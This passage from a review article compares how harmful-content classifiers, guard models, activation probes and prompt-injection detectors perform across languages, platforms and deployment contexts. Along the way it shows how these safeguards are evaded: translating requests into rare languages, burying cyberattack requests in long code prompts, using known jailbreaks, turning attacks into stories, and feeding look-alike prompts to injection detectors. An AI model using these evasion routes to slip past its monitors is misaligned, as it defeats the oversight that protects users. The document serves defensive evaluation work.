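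The fine-tuned model generally did worse in other languages than the same model without fine-tuning. Results were lowest in Arabic and Hindi. Edman and colleagues attribute this to the languages' scripts, and suggest that Chinese did better because the model's general training included more of it. Among the types of hate, the model was especially weak on slurs, which makes sense because a slur usually belongs to one language. A second version, fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples per dataset, generally did better on HateCheck than the model without fine-tuning. A small amount of English training therefore seems to teach the model the task without making it too specific to English, as a larger amount seems to do.

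The fully trained model was nearly perfect on harmless text in every language. Edman and colleagues think it handles ordinary text well because of its general training. It could equally be that the model rarely flags anything outside English, as was the case with Dang's BERT classifier. A model that flags little will score well on harmless text, so these scores are reassuring only if recall is also high. Nozza's false alarms don't necessarily contradict these scores, because she used older models and real posts in which taboo words are common.

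### Language or labelling rule?

A classifier may fail on a dataset in another language because of the language itself or because the dataset defines offensiveness differently. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They trained a multilingual BERT model on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and tested it on MLMA, which has English, French and Arabic posts. They estimated the dataset effect from the drop in performance between the OLID and MLMA English test sets, and the language effect from any further drop in French or Arabic.

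Changing the dataset lowered the classifier's score more than changing the language did. The score fell 36.4 points, from 79.5 on OLID to 43.1 on the English part of MLMA. It was 36.6 on the French part and 25.4 on the Arabic part, which is 6.5 and 17.7 points lower than on the English part.

OLID focuses on direct insults and profanity. MLMA's posts came from searches for words about identity, and they include many indirect slights. Ren and colleagues made the two datasets differ further by counting every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so even a post labelled "fearful" counted.

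The exact split should be treated with some caution because macro-F1 is sensitive to the proportion of offensive posts, which ranges from 73% to 88% across the languages in MLMA. Flagging every post would have given a macro-F1 of 47 in English, 44 in French and 42 in Arabic, better than the classifier in all three. Some of what Ren and colleagues call a dataset or language effect is therefore the effect of prior shift on the score. They also conclude that the balance between offensive and harmless posts matters more than the distance between languages, but their data can't separate the two explanations because their only three languages, English, French and Arabic, come in the same order by balance as by distance from English.

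Continuing to train the classifier on 500 Arabic posts raised its Arabic score from 25.4 to 68.4 but lowered its score on OLID from 79.5 to 65.5. Training on 500 French posts instead lowered the OLID score to 53.0. The OLID score fell furthest after training on 500 English posts from MLMA, to an average of 43.5 across three runs that ranged from 24.8 to 68.6. Changing the labelling rule within the same language apparently erased more of what the classifier had learned than changing the language did.

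Keeping OLID posts in the training mix avoided most of this. Ren and colleagues tried three ways of doing so, and all three lowered the OLID score by 3.2 to 4.1 points while raising the MLMA scores by 8 to 43 points. With one of them, macro-F1 fell by 4.1 points but recall on offensive posts fell from 67.9% to 50.0%, which an operator who looked only at macro-F1 would miss. Ren and colleagues ran each method only once, so the differences between the three mean little.

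The five-country study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, better isolates the effect of the labelling rule, because all its annotators judged the same English posts. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the Singaporean majority's labels would still miss some posts that most Australians consider hateful. More English training data would not fix this, because the text alone often doesn't show which country's rule applies. The 14-language pool is easier in this respect, because the language of a post is at least a clue to the rule.

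### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

Outsiders rarely learn how a platform's classifiers differ between languages. One exception is a review by the consultancy BSR (2022) of how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review and gave BSR access to internal data.

At the time, Meta had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its systems proactively detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic, which BSR attributed largely to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rules on designated terrorist organisations. Meta wrongly removed posts and missed harmful ones in both languages, but wrongful removals were more common per user in Arabic, while harmful posts stayed up more often in Hebrew. BSR blamed the missed Hebrew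 posts mainly on the lack of a classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff just before the crisis.

Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, according to The Intercept (2022), which quotes BSR's review. The dialect is less common than others, and the training labels came from human reviewers who often lacked the linguistic and cultural knowledge to judge it, so a classifier would learn their mistakes. BSR is more tentative in its own list of possible causes, where it asks Meta to investigate whether error rates were higher for Palestinian Arabic.

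The BSR review is good evidence of which classifiers existed and the direction of the errors, but it contains no recall or false-positive rate for either language. Meta had not measured the harmful posts it failed to remove or estimated how common such posts were in each country, and BSR judged the internal data unfit for detailed publication.

In its response, Meta (2022) reported that it had since launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier. Meta's final update (2025) describes a system introduced in November 2024 that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors but gives no error rates. The update announces no changes to the classifiers themselves, but if Meta still trains them on moderators' decisions, better routing could eventually improve the training labels too.

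BSR had also found that Meta recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target, and so could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the crisis. BSR recommended tracking hate speech by the group under attack. Meta declined, citing limited resources and other priorities.

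## Guard models across languages

Only some guard models work better in other languages than a small classifier fine-tuned on English posts, even though guard models are built on language models trained on text in many languages. Others score well in English but do worse in Arabic than a program that flags every prompt.

### Seventeen languages on PolyGuardPrompts

PolyGuardPrompts contains roughly 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI on two small guard models, describes the set as human-verified machine translations of an English corpus and real multilingual conversations. The HaloGuard models have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and classify only users' prompts. The report gives error rates by language group, but the table names Arabic, Hindi and Thai individually because each is the only language from its group in PolyGuardPrompts.

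| Language | Recall, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 0.8B | Recall, 4B | False-positive rate, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 99.7% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% |
| Ten European languages | 99.0% | 16.2% | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 98.6% | 22.5% | 98.1% | 17.6% |
| Arabic | 98.0% | 22.9% | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Hindi | 94.2% | 68.5% | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Thai | 91.3% | 62.7% | 88.0% | 52.6% |

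The smaller guard flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but could not match English performance in either language, because it would further lower recall, which is already below the English level. The guard is worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones in these languages than in English. The 4B guard raises fewer false alarms in Hindi and Thai but misses more harmful prompts, as the smaller guard would with a higher threshold.

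The guard does about as well in the other languages as in English. The report makes the gap look wider because it compares their false-positive rates with 4.3%, the smaller guard's average on seven English benchmarks. On PolyGuardPrompts, the English rate is 22.1%, and the rates for the European languages are lower. It isn't clear why the English rate is so much higher on this set.

The cause of the Hindi and Thai results remains unexplained. Astroware AI attributes them to thin safety coverage, saying that their language groups have the smallest shares of harmful training examples, 28.7% and 30.1%. But its own table shows smaller shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), the European group (26.7%) and languages in Arabic script (27.7%), all of which transferred well. The Indic group also had the largest share of examples meant to prevent false alarms, which are harmless but resemble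 harmful ones.

An earlier version of the guard had the kind of shortcut described for Swahili. The developers had translated only the harmful examples, and the guard then flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They now translate a harmless counterpart along with each harmful prompt, which they say reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### What an F1 score leaves out

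For other guards on PolyGuardPrompts, the available figures by language are F1 scores. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report by a team at Alibaba on its own guard, compares 16 models and settings. These are some of the results:

| Guard | English | Arabic | Japanese | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 89.8 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 88.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
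| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.2 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 88.3 | 83.5 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.8 | 52.8 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.8 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 82.6 | 49.8 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 56.6 | 40.5 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

WildGuard and PolyGuard score nearly the same in English but 33 points apart in Arabic, so a guard model's English score doesn't reliably predict its scores in other languages. WildGuard's developers built it on an English corpus. PolyGuard's developers trained it on many languages and also made the test set used for this comparison, which may give PolyGuard some advantage.

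HaloGuard's error rates and F1 scores imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful. A classifier that flagged every prompt would then have an F1 of 60. HaloGuard's scores of 66.2 in Hindi and 66.6 in Thai are poor against that baseline, and WildGuard's score in Arabic is below it.

The same arithmetic shows that F1 constrains recall only loosely. WildGuard's F1 of 52.8 in Arabic is compatible with any recall from 36%, if it raises no false alarms, to 83%, if it flags every harmless prompt. For NemotronGuard in Japanese, the range is 27% to 63%. Both guards must miss many harmful prompts, but an operator couldn't tell from F1 alone whether WildGuard misses one in six in Arabic or almost two in three.

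Some of the gap between languages may come from where the threshold is set. The Alibaba team also tested Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. In loose mode, which counts "controversial" verdicts as safe, the 8B model had F1 scores of 76.0 in English and 42.7 in Arabic. In strict mode it scored 86.1 and 88.7. The model apparently detected a problem in many of the Arabic prompts but labeled them controversial instead of unsafe. Aziz and colleagues found similarly low scores for harmful prompts in low-resource languages. However, strict mode may simply flag far more prompts of every kind, and F1 scores alone can't rule that out.

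These comparisons on PolyGuardPrompts mainly test how guard models handle a change of language. The set can contain a harm specific to Thailand only if it came up in one of the real conversations. It also includes none of the seven African languages in HaloGuard's training data.

### Prompts adapted to African countries

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried to represent local harms more closely. Their dataset covers ten African languages, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. The language model Grok 3 wrote scenarios in English for each country, about topics such as ethnic tensions and political grievances, and then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts per scenario. People from each country checked the scenarios and labelled the prompts. Google Translate translated the prompts into the African languages, and annotators corrected the translations.

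Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1 or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. About half the prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would score around 50. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version did better than the 27-billion one. Azime and colleagues also found that the models best at recognising unsafe intent often had the largest gaps between English and the African languages, perhaps because a guard model's score has less room to drop in other languages if it is already low in English.

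Those gaps measure only the effect of language, since the English prompts describe the same local situations. Because a model wrote the prompts in English, they probably include few slurs or coded phrases that exist only in Yoruba or Amharic. AfriGuard therefore tests local situations much better than it tests local vocabulary.

Machine translation can also change how harmful a text is. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which describes a Hausa safety dataset, notes that Google Translate softens harmful language, so human editors had to restore the harmful intent in part of the data. Without this editing, a guard may appear to miss harm when the translated text is milder than its label. Automatic checks can't replace human editors in every language. Astroware AI used a language model to reject softened translations, but in a trial the model rejected 29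 of 30 Amharic translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate. The company turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares literal translations with culturally adapted ones. Its dataset, LoDNA, starts from English questions that a model should refuse to answer. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of these questions, then rewrote each one to sound like something people in their community would say, keeping the harmful intent.

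The study measures neither a guard model's verdicts nor refusals in generated text. It looks at activations inside ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Like Aziz and colleagues, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. In English this gives a direction r, and in each other language a second difference, d. They then calculated how much of the English difference d retained:

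retained share = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%

A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English, and 0% means that their averages along that direction are the same. At one middle layer, the value was between −8% and 9% for 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, with 27% for literal translations and 28% for adapted ones.

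Adapting prompts rather than translating them literally made little difference. The retained share was lower for adapted prompts in 10 of the 12 combinations, but by one point on average and never by more than 3.2. This measure may not be sensitive enough to show a larger effect, since hardly any of the English difference remained after literal translation.

The low shares are hard to reconcile with the AUCs above 0.85 that Aziz and colleagues reported for most of their languages. One possible reason is that Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used only English. Scores can also rank prompts well despite a small difference between averages if they vary little within a language. Oppong and colleagues also trained a probe on English activations, the closest their study comes to a harm classifier. It often gave harmful prompts in Hausa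 and Twi a low probability of being unsafe, though the results varied considerably by layer.

### Guards that judge an agent's actions

Some guard models check each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. They read the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and the proposed next step, such as sending an email or making a payment. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated the request and left the rest unchanged. Both authors work at Kontext, a security company. They released all 489,000 verdicts, so others can check the figures.

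Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps (352 unsafe and 868 safe) based on 58 requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash translated the requests into French, German, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Because guards sometimes change their verdicts after trivial edits, the researchers also ran a placebo that altered only the spacing of the English request. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the placebo from the share that changed after translation. The table gives the difference in percentage points for nine of the 19 guards they tested, all with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

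| Guards below 13B | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four models built to judge agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The effect grows as the language gets rarer, and it is about twice as large or more in guards trained for this job. Wording doesn't explain it, since rewording the English requests in six ways changed at most 1.4 percentage points more of any general-purpose guard's verdicts than the placebo did.

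A changed verdict can be an improvement, so the error rates matter more. Here are some of the guards, with their rates in English and the changes in percentage points after translation:

| Guard | Recall in English | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic | False-positive rate in English | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
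| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | −0.4 | not run | 7.2% | +0.5 | not run |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +0.3 | +1.7 | 33.8% | +4.1 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0% | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3% | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −4.3 | −7.4 | 17.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger find that open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tend to block more harmless steps after translation, while every statistically significant loss of recall is in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B misses about one in seven of the unsafe steps that it catches in English.

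Thresholds may explain this contrast as well as size does. Several of the mid-sized guards catch every unsafe step in English but also block about a third of the harmless ones. With such a low threshold, an unsafe step could look somewhat less suspicious in Amharic and still get blocked. AgentDoG, a guard with only 4 billion parameters, also catches every unsafe step in English and loses no recall in the other languages, but it blocks 67% of harmless steps. Most of the guards that lose recall in other languages already have lower recall in English.

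Results for frontier guards, meaning the most capable commercial models, changed by about one point at most. But Gemini was the only frontier guard tested in the two rarest languages, Swahili and Amharic, because those runs did not include Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2. Gemini also gave the same verdict on every step when the researchers removed the request altogether, which shows that it could judge these steps without the request. Its perfect stability in Amharic therefore doesn't show how well it understands the language.

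The changes are concentrated in a few requests. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps for one question about Paris hotels, but 92% after the question was translated into Turkish. With only 58 requests, a few cases like this can shift an average, and the researchers warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Neither researcher reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those requests with back-translation and two language models.

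The mixture of languages may be part of the problem. In about 60% of the steps, the history restates most of the request in English, so after translation the guard sees an English version next to an Amharic one. Some guards changed more verdicts on these steps, possibly because the two versions looked inconsistent. Others changed more where nothing restated the request, which suggests that they treated the foreign language itself as suspicious. A real agent serving an Amharic speaker would produce the same mixture if it reasoned in English, but not if it reasoned in Amharic.

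### The same policy in English and Farsi

When operators write their own policy for a guard, the language of that policy may also matter. Pakzad and Nissani tested this for Mozilla.ai in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, using 30 questions that asylum seekers or asylum officers might ask a chatbot, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered the questions. Three guards then scored every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

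The guard model Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, gave scores at least two points apart in 78 of 180 cases (43%). GPT-5-nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in about 15% of cases. The third guard, FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, gave scores two points apart in only three cases.

Some of these differences may not be due to language. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, and there was no control. In LinguaGuardBench, a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed, so the 15% may be partly noise, though Glider's 43% is harder to attribute to noise.

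Pakzad and Nissani point out that FlowJudge's consistency across languages is not reassuring, because it gave nearly every answer a high score. One of them, who is fluent in Farsi, scored the answers by hand. Compared with those scores, FlowJudge overrated GPT-4o's answers by 0.43 points in English and 0.93 in Farsi, and Mistral Small's by 0.43 and 1.18. The gap was larger in Farsi because the human scores dropped and FlowJudge's did not. A guard can therefore be consistent across languages because it fails to detect that the answers are worse in one of them. The comparison used only one annotator and 30 questions per language, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable.

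The questions do include harms specific to their setting. For example, telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy could expose them to arrest or deportation, even though it sounds like ordinary consular advice. Pakzad and Nissani suggest naming such risks in policies and including examples of safe and unsafe answers, but they have not yet tested whether this helps.

### Does a larger model close the gap?

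Making guard models larger may not close the gap between languages. The best evidence that it could is Qwen 3.8 27B, which hardly changed in Swahili or Amharic on LinguaGuardBench. But Nemotron 3.5 30B, a model of similar size, blocked noticeably more harmless steps in Amharic. On PolyGuardPrompts, size helps only a little. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's average across languages is 5.2 points below its English score at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.0 at 4 billion and 3.2 at 8 billion.

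Training data appears to matter more than model size, at least for guards this small. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats WildGuard by 31 points in Arabic with less than a tenth of the parameters. Azime and colleagues report that guards trained on their African data rivalled models up to 30 times larger. A frontier model might not need such data, but the only results here for a frontier guard in a rare language are Gemini's, and Gemini didn't need to read the request.

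The other reading is that translated tests understate the gap, because they leave out the harms a guard is most likely to miss. This is almost certainly true of slurs and codes that exist in only one language, since a translation from English cannot produce them. How much including them would change the results is unknown. Adapting the prompts in LoDNA barely changed the measurements, but the adapted prompts still contain the same requests as the English ones. The low scores on AfriGuard are weaker evidence than they appear, because ShieldGemma, with an F1 of 53.1 there, averages 47.2 on PolyGuardPrompts. The two scores are calculated slightly differently, but ShieldGemma clearly does badly even without African content. Translated tests can also overstate the gap, since softened translations can make a guard seem to miss more than it does.

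Both readings could be right about different harms. A large guard may detect a bomb request in any language it can process and still miss a Hausa code word if it hasn't been given the meaning. The evidence that large guards detect such requests across languages is decent for widely used languages and thin for rare ones. Testing whether they miss local code words would require running them on prompts that Hausa speakers wrote from scratch, and reporting recall and false alarms separately.

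## Detection across platforms and deployment contexts

Harms can be specific to a context as well as to a language. A coded insult may circulate on only one platform. A request for help with a cyberattack may appear within a million tokens of harmless code, or become clear only after several turns of conversation. When an AI agent reads web pages and calls tools, an attack may arrive in a tool's output instead of the user's message. A classifier trained on short English prompts may miss all of these, even when they are entirely in English.

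### Probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues tested detection across contexts with the cyberattack probes they built for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on some contexts and tested them on others.

| Data | In training | Used to set the threshold | In the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
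| Harmless security conversations with many turns | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over many turns | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks in long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

A "yes" in the training column can reflect very few examples. Of the 3,175 training examples the researchers list, only 41 are attacks over many turns.

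The long prompts differ greatly from the training data. Short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts average more than 900,000. The researchers made long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or between whole repositories of public code. They also made story prompts by having Gemini 2.5 Pro work each short attack into a narrative, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful.

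### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The simple probe described earlier averages the scores of all the tokens. If s_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens, this mean probe computes:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

An attention probe also learns a number a_j that determines how much token j counts, and computes a weighted average:

score = Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j)

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, keeps only the highest score:

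score = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_n)

The real attention and MultiMax probes do this several times in parallel, with different learned weights, and add up the results.

Suppose a prompt contains a 20-token request for an attack. Each of those tokens scores 8, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0. If the attention probe has learned an attention logit of 6 for the attack tokens and 0 for the others, each attack token gets e^6, or about 403, times the weight of any other token.

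| Probe | Score with 100 tokens | Score with 900,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 7.9 | −0.9 |
| MultiMax | 8 | 8 |

All three probes flag the short prompt, but only MultiMax flags the long one. The mean probe fails once the prompt has more than 160 ordinary tokens, and the attention probe fails at about 64,500. In the long prompt, ordinary tokens outnumber attack tokens by about 45,000 to 1, so the attention probe's weight of 403 on attack tokens is far too small. Training on short prompts does little to increase this weight, because 403 already gives the attack tokens 99% of the total weight in those prompts.

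Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, since every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores 8 by accident. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, but a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens almost certainly does.

Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise that averages the scores within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. With equal weights, a stray token scoring 8 among nine ordinary ones scoring −1 averages (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1, so the probe doesn't flag it. Ten attack tokens in a row still average 8. Their version uses attention weights within each window, and they chose it for further experiments.

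### Error rates by context

The results mostly follow this pattern. The next table gives the false-positive rates on harmless data and the share of attacks missed. The "long-trained" probe is an attention probe whose training data also included long prompts. The last column is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted as a classifier.

| Test data | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Windows | Long-trained | Flash |
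| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **False positives** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | | |
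| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over many turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 20.7% |

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those in long prompts. It raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' own claim that attention probes flag too much on long inputs. MultiMax caught nearly every long attack but also flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 parallel maxima instead of ten flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The windowed probe avoided both the missed attacks and the false alarms without any long prompts in training.

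Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The windows are a cheap alternative, but the researchers could design them only because they knew prompt length would change and understood why averaging fails on long prompts. Someone who doesn't know that a slur exists can't design for it in the same way.

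Some differences in the table are small in absolute terms. The false-positive rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably has only 61 conversations. If so, the gap between 3.3% and 11.5% is five conversations.

The failure on long attacks barely shows in the researchers' weighted error score, which was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the windowed one. An earlier version of the score gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight. With thresholds chosen for that version, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks and still scored 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and better than Flash at 1.32%. An operator comparing only these scores could have deployed a probe that misses almost all attacks hidden in long documents.

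### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

To avoid running a language model on every prompt, Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that first scores each prompt with a probe. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold as harmless, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify.

At its lowest, the cascade's error was below that of either the probe or Flash alone. This happened when the cascade passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the share is given as about 3% in an appendix. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

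A cascade helps only if the probe's score is uncertain. In the worked example, the mean probe gives the long attack the same score as a harmless document, so the prompt would never reach the language model. The same could happen with a harm absent from the probe's training data. The language model also misses some attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long ones.

Detecting attacks that span many turns or are rewritten as stories remains an unsolved problem. The windowed probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the story attacks, and even Flash missed 14% and 21%. One probe trained with attention but switched to the maximum in use missed only 3% and 4%, but it also flagged 70% of harmless security conversations and 44% of harmless long prompts, which would make it useless in practice.

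Better attacks would probably raise these error rates. An automated search for better instructions to the attacking model raised that model's success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%, and an attacker can try more than once. Kramár and colleagues say their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but does not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

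McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use activations from Llama-3.3-70B and are designed to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to generate training examples that varied in tone, length, language and style.

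The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools. The probes' mean AUC was above 0.91, even though they were not trained on any examples from these sources.

Averages and attention worked better than maxima here, the opposite of the result with Gemini's long prompts. One reason is probably that the test conversations had at most 4,000 tokens, so a few important tokens were much less diluted. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. By contrast, one sentence can turn a lot of harmless code into a request for an attack.

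Some dilution occurred even in short texts. In hand-written tests, the probe gave lower scores to harmful requests inside harmless ones, such as a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people on the street. Trigger words also caused false positives. The probe classified a question about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

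The two studies also use different measures. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best high-stakes probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. The windowed Gemini probe caught 91% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. The tasks are too different to compare these results directly, and the high-stakes probes' high AUC doesn't show that they are more reliable. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using them as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a closer look.

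The test data was also easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test sets, so what counted as high-stakes stayed the same while the texts changed, which rules out most concept shift. The researchers also discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or was unsure about, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong. Most of the test conversations came from people who weren't trying to evade a detector, whereas the hardest Gemini tests were disguised attacks.

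Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes. With more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The original synthetic examples remained useful even when 256 conversations from the new context were available. However, an operator may not find enough examples of a harm that is rare and confined to one context.

Performance in a new context can also depend on training settings unrelated to the harm. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model for comparison. Its AUC on the tool-use conversations was either about 0.9 or below 0.7, depending on how many batches of examples it processed before each update. A developer without tool-use data couldn't have known which setting to choose.

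### Prompt-injection detectors

Agents that use tools also face prompt injection, in which text from a user, web page or tool tries to override the model's instructions. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts, which included both injections and ordinary harmful requests. They then tested the detectors on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three new sets:

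- a broad set, with harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca
- a look-alike set, with injections from one dataset and harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain suspicious words such as "ignore"
- a standard set of injections and harmless prompts from a benchmark by Qualifire

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 and, in brackets, recall at a 1% false-positive rate. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fine-tuned language models similar to BERT. The embedding detector uses a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning, plus hand-written rules for spotting attempts to override instructions.

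| Detector | Same sources | Broad | Look-alike | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 60 (28%) | 50 (11%) | 81 (23%) | 67 (4%) |
| Embeddings and rules | 84 (51%) | 73 (19%) | 65 (1%) | 73 (6%) |
| RoBERTa | 95 (55%) | 75 (44%) | 64 (11%) | 64 (10%) |
| DeBERTa | 93 (74%) | 75 (34%) | 73 (35%) | 64 (10%) |

No detector was best on every test set. The detector that counts words and two-word phrases had the worst macro-F1 on the original sources and on the broad set, but the best on the look-alike set. A developer who chose a detector using held-out data from the original sources would have rejected this one.

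The ranking also depends on the measure. On the look-alike set, the detector based on word counts had the highest macro-F1, but DeBERTa caught more injections at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are averages over three training runs, and DeBERTa's recall had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. The changes in ranking between test sets are clearer than the exact gap between any two detectors.

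Features that help a detector in one context can hurt it in another. Akinrele and Gowda gave the word-count detector extra features for explicit attack phrases, such as references to the system prompt. Its macro-F1 rose from 50 to 56 on the broad set but fell from 81 to 62 on the look-alike set, where harmless prompts also contain such phrases. The AUC on the look-alike set fell too, from 0.92 to 0.78, so a different threshold would not have restored the lost performance.

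In other cases, the threshold does seem to be the problem. RoBERTa had a higher AUC than the embedding detector on the standard set (0.84 versus 0.80), but its macro-F1 was nine points lower. Akinrele and Gowda set every threshold on validation data in which about 72% of prompts were attacks, whereas attacks made up half of each new test set. This difference, along with differences in the prompts themselves, may have made the thresholds unsuitable.

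LLM Guard, an existing tool that the researchers did not retrain, had the same problem. Its macro-F1 was 72 on the standard set and 45 on the look-alike set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught no injections in the look-alike set.

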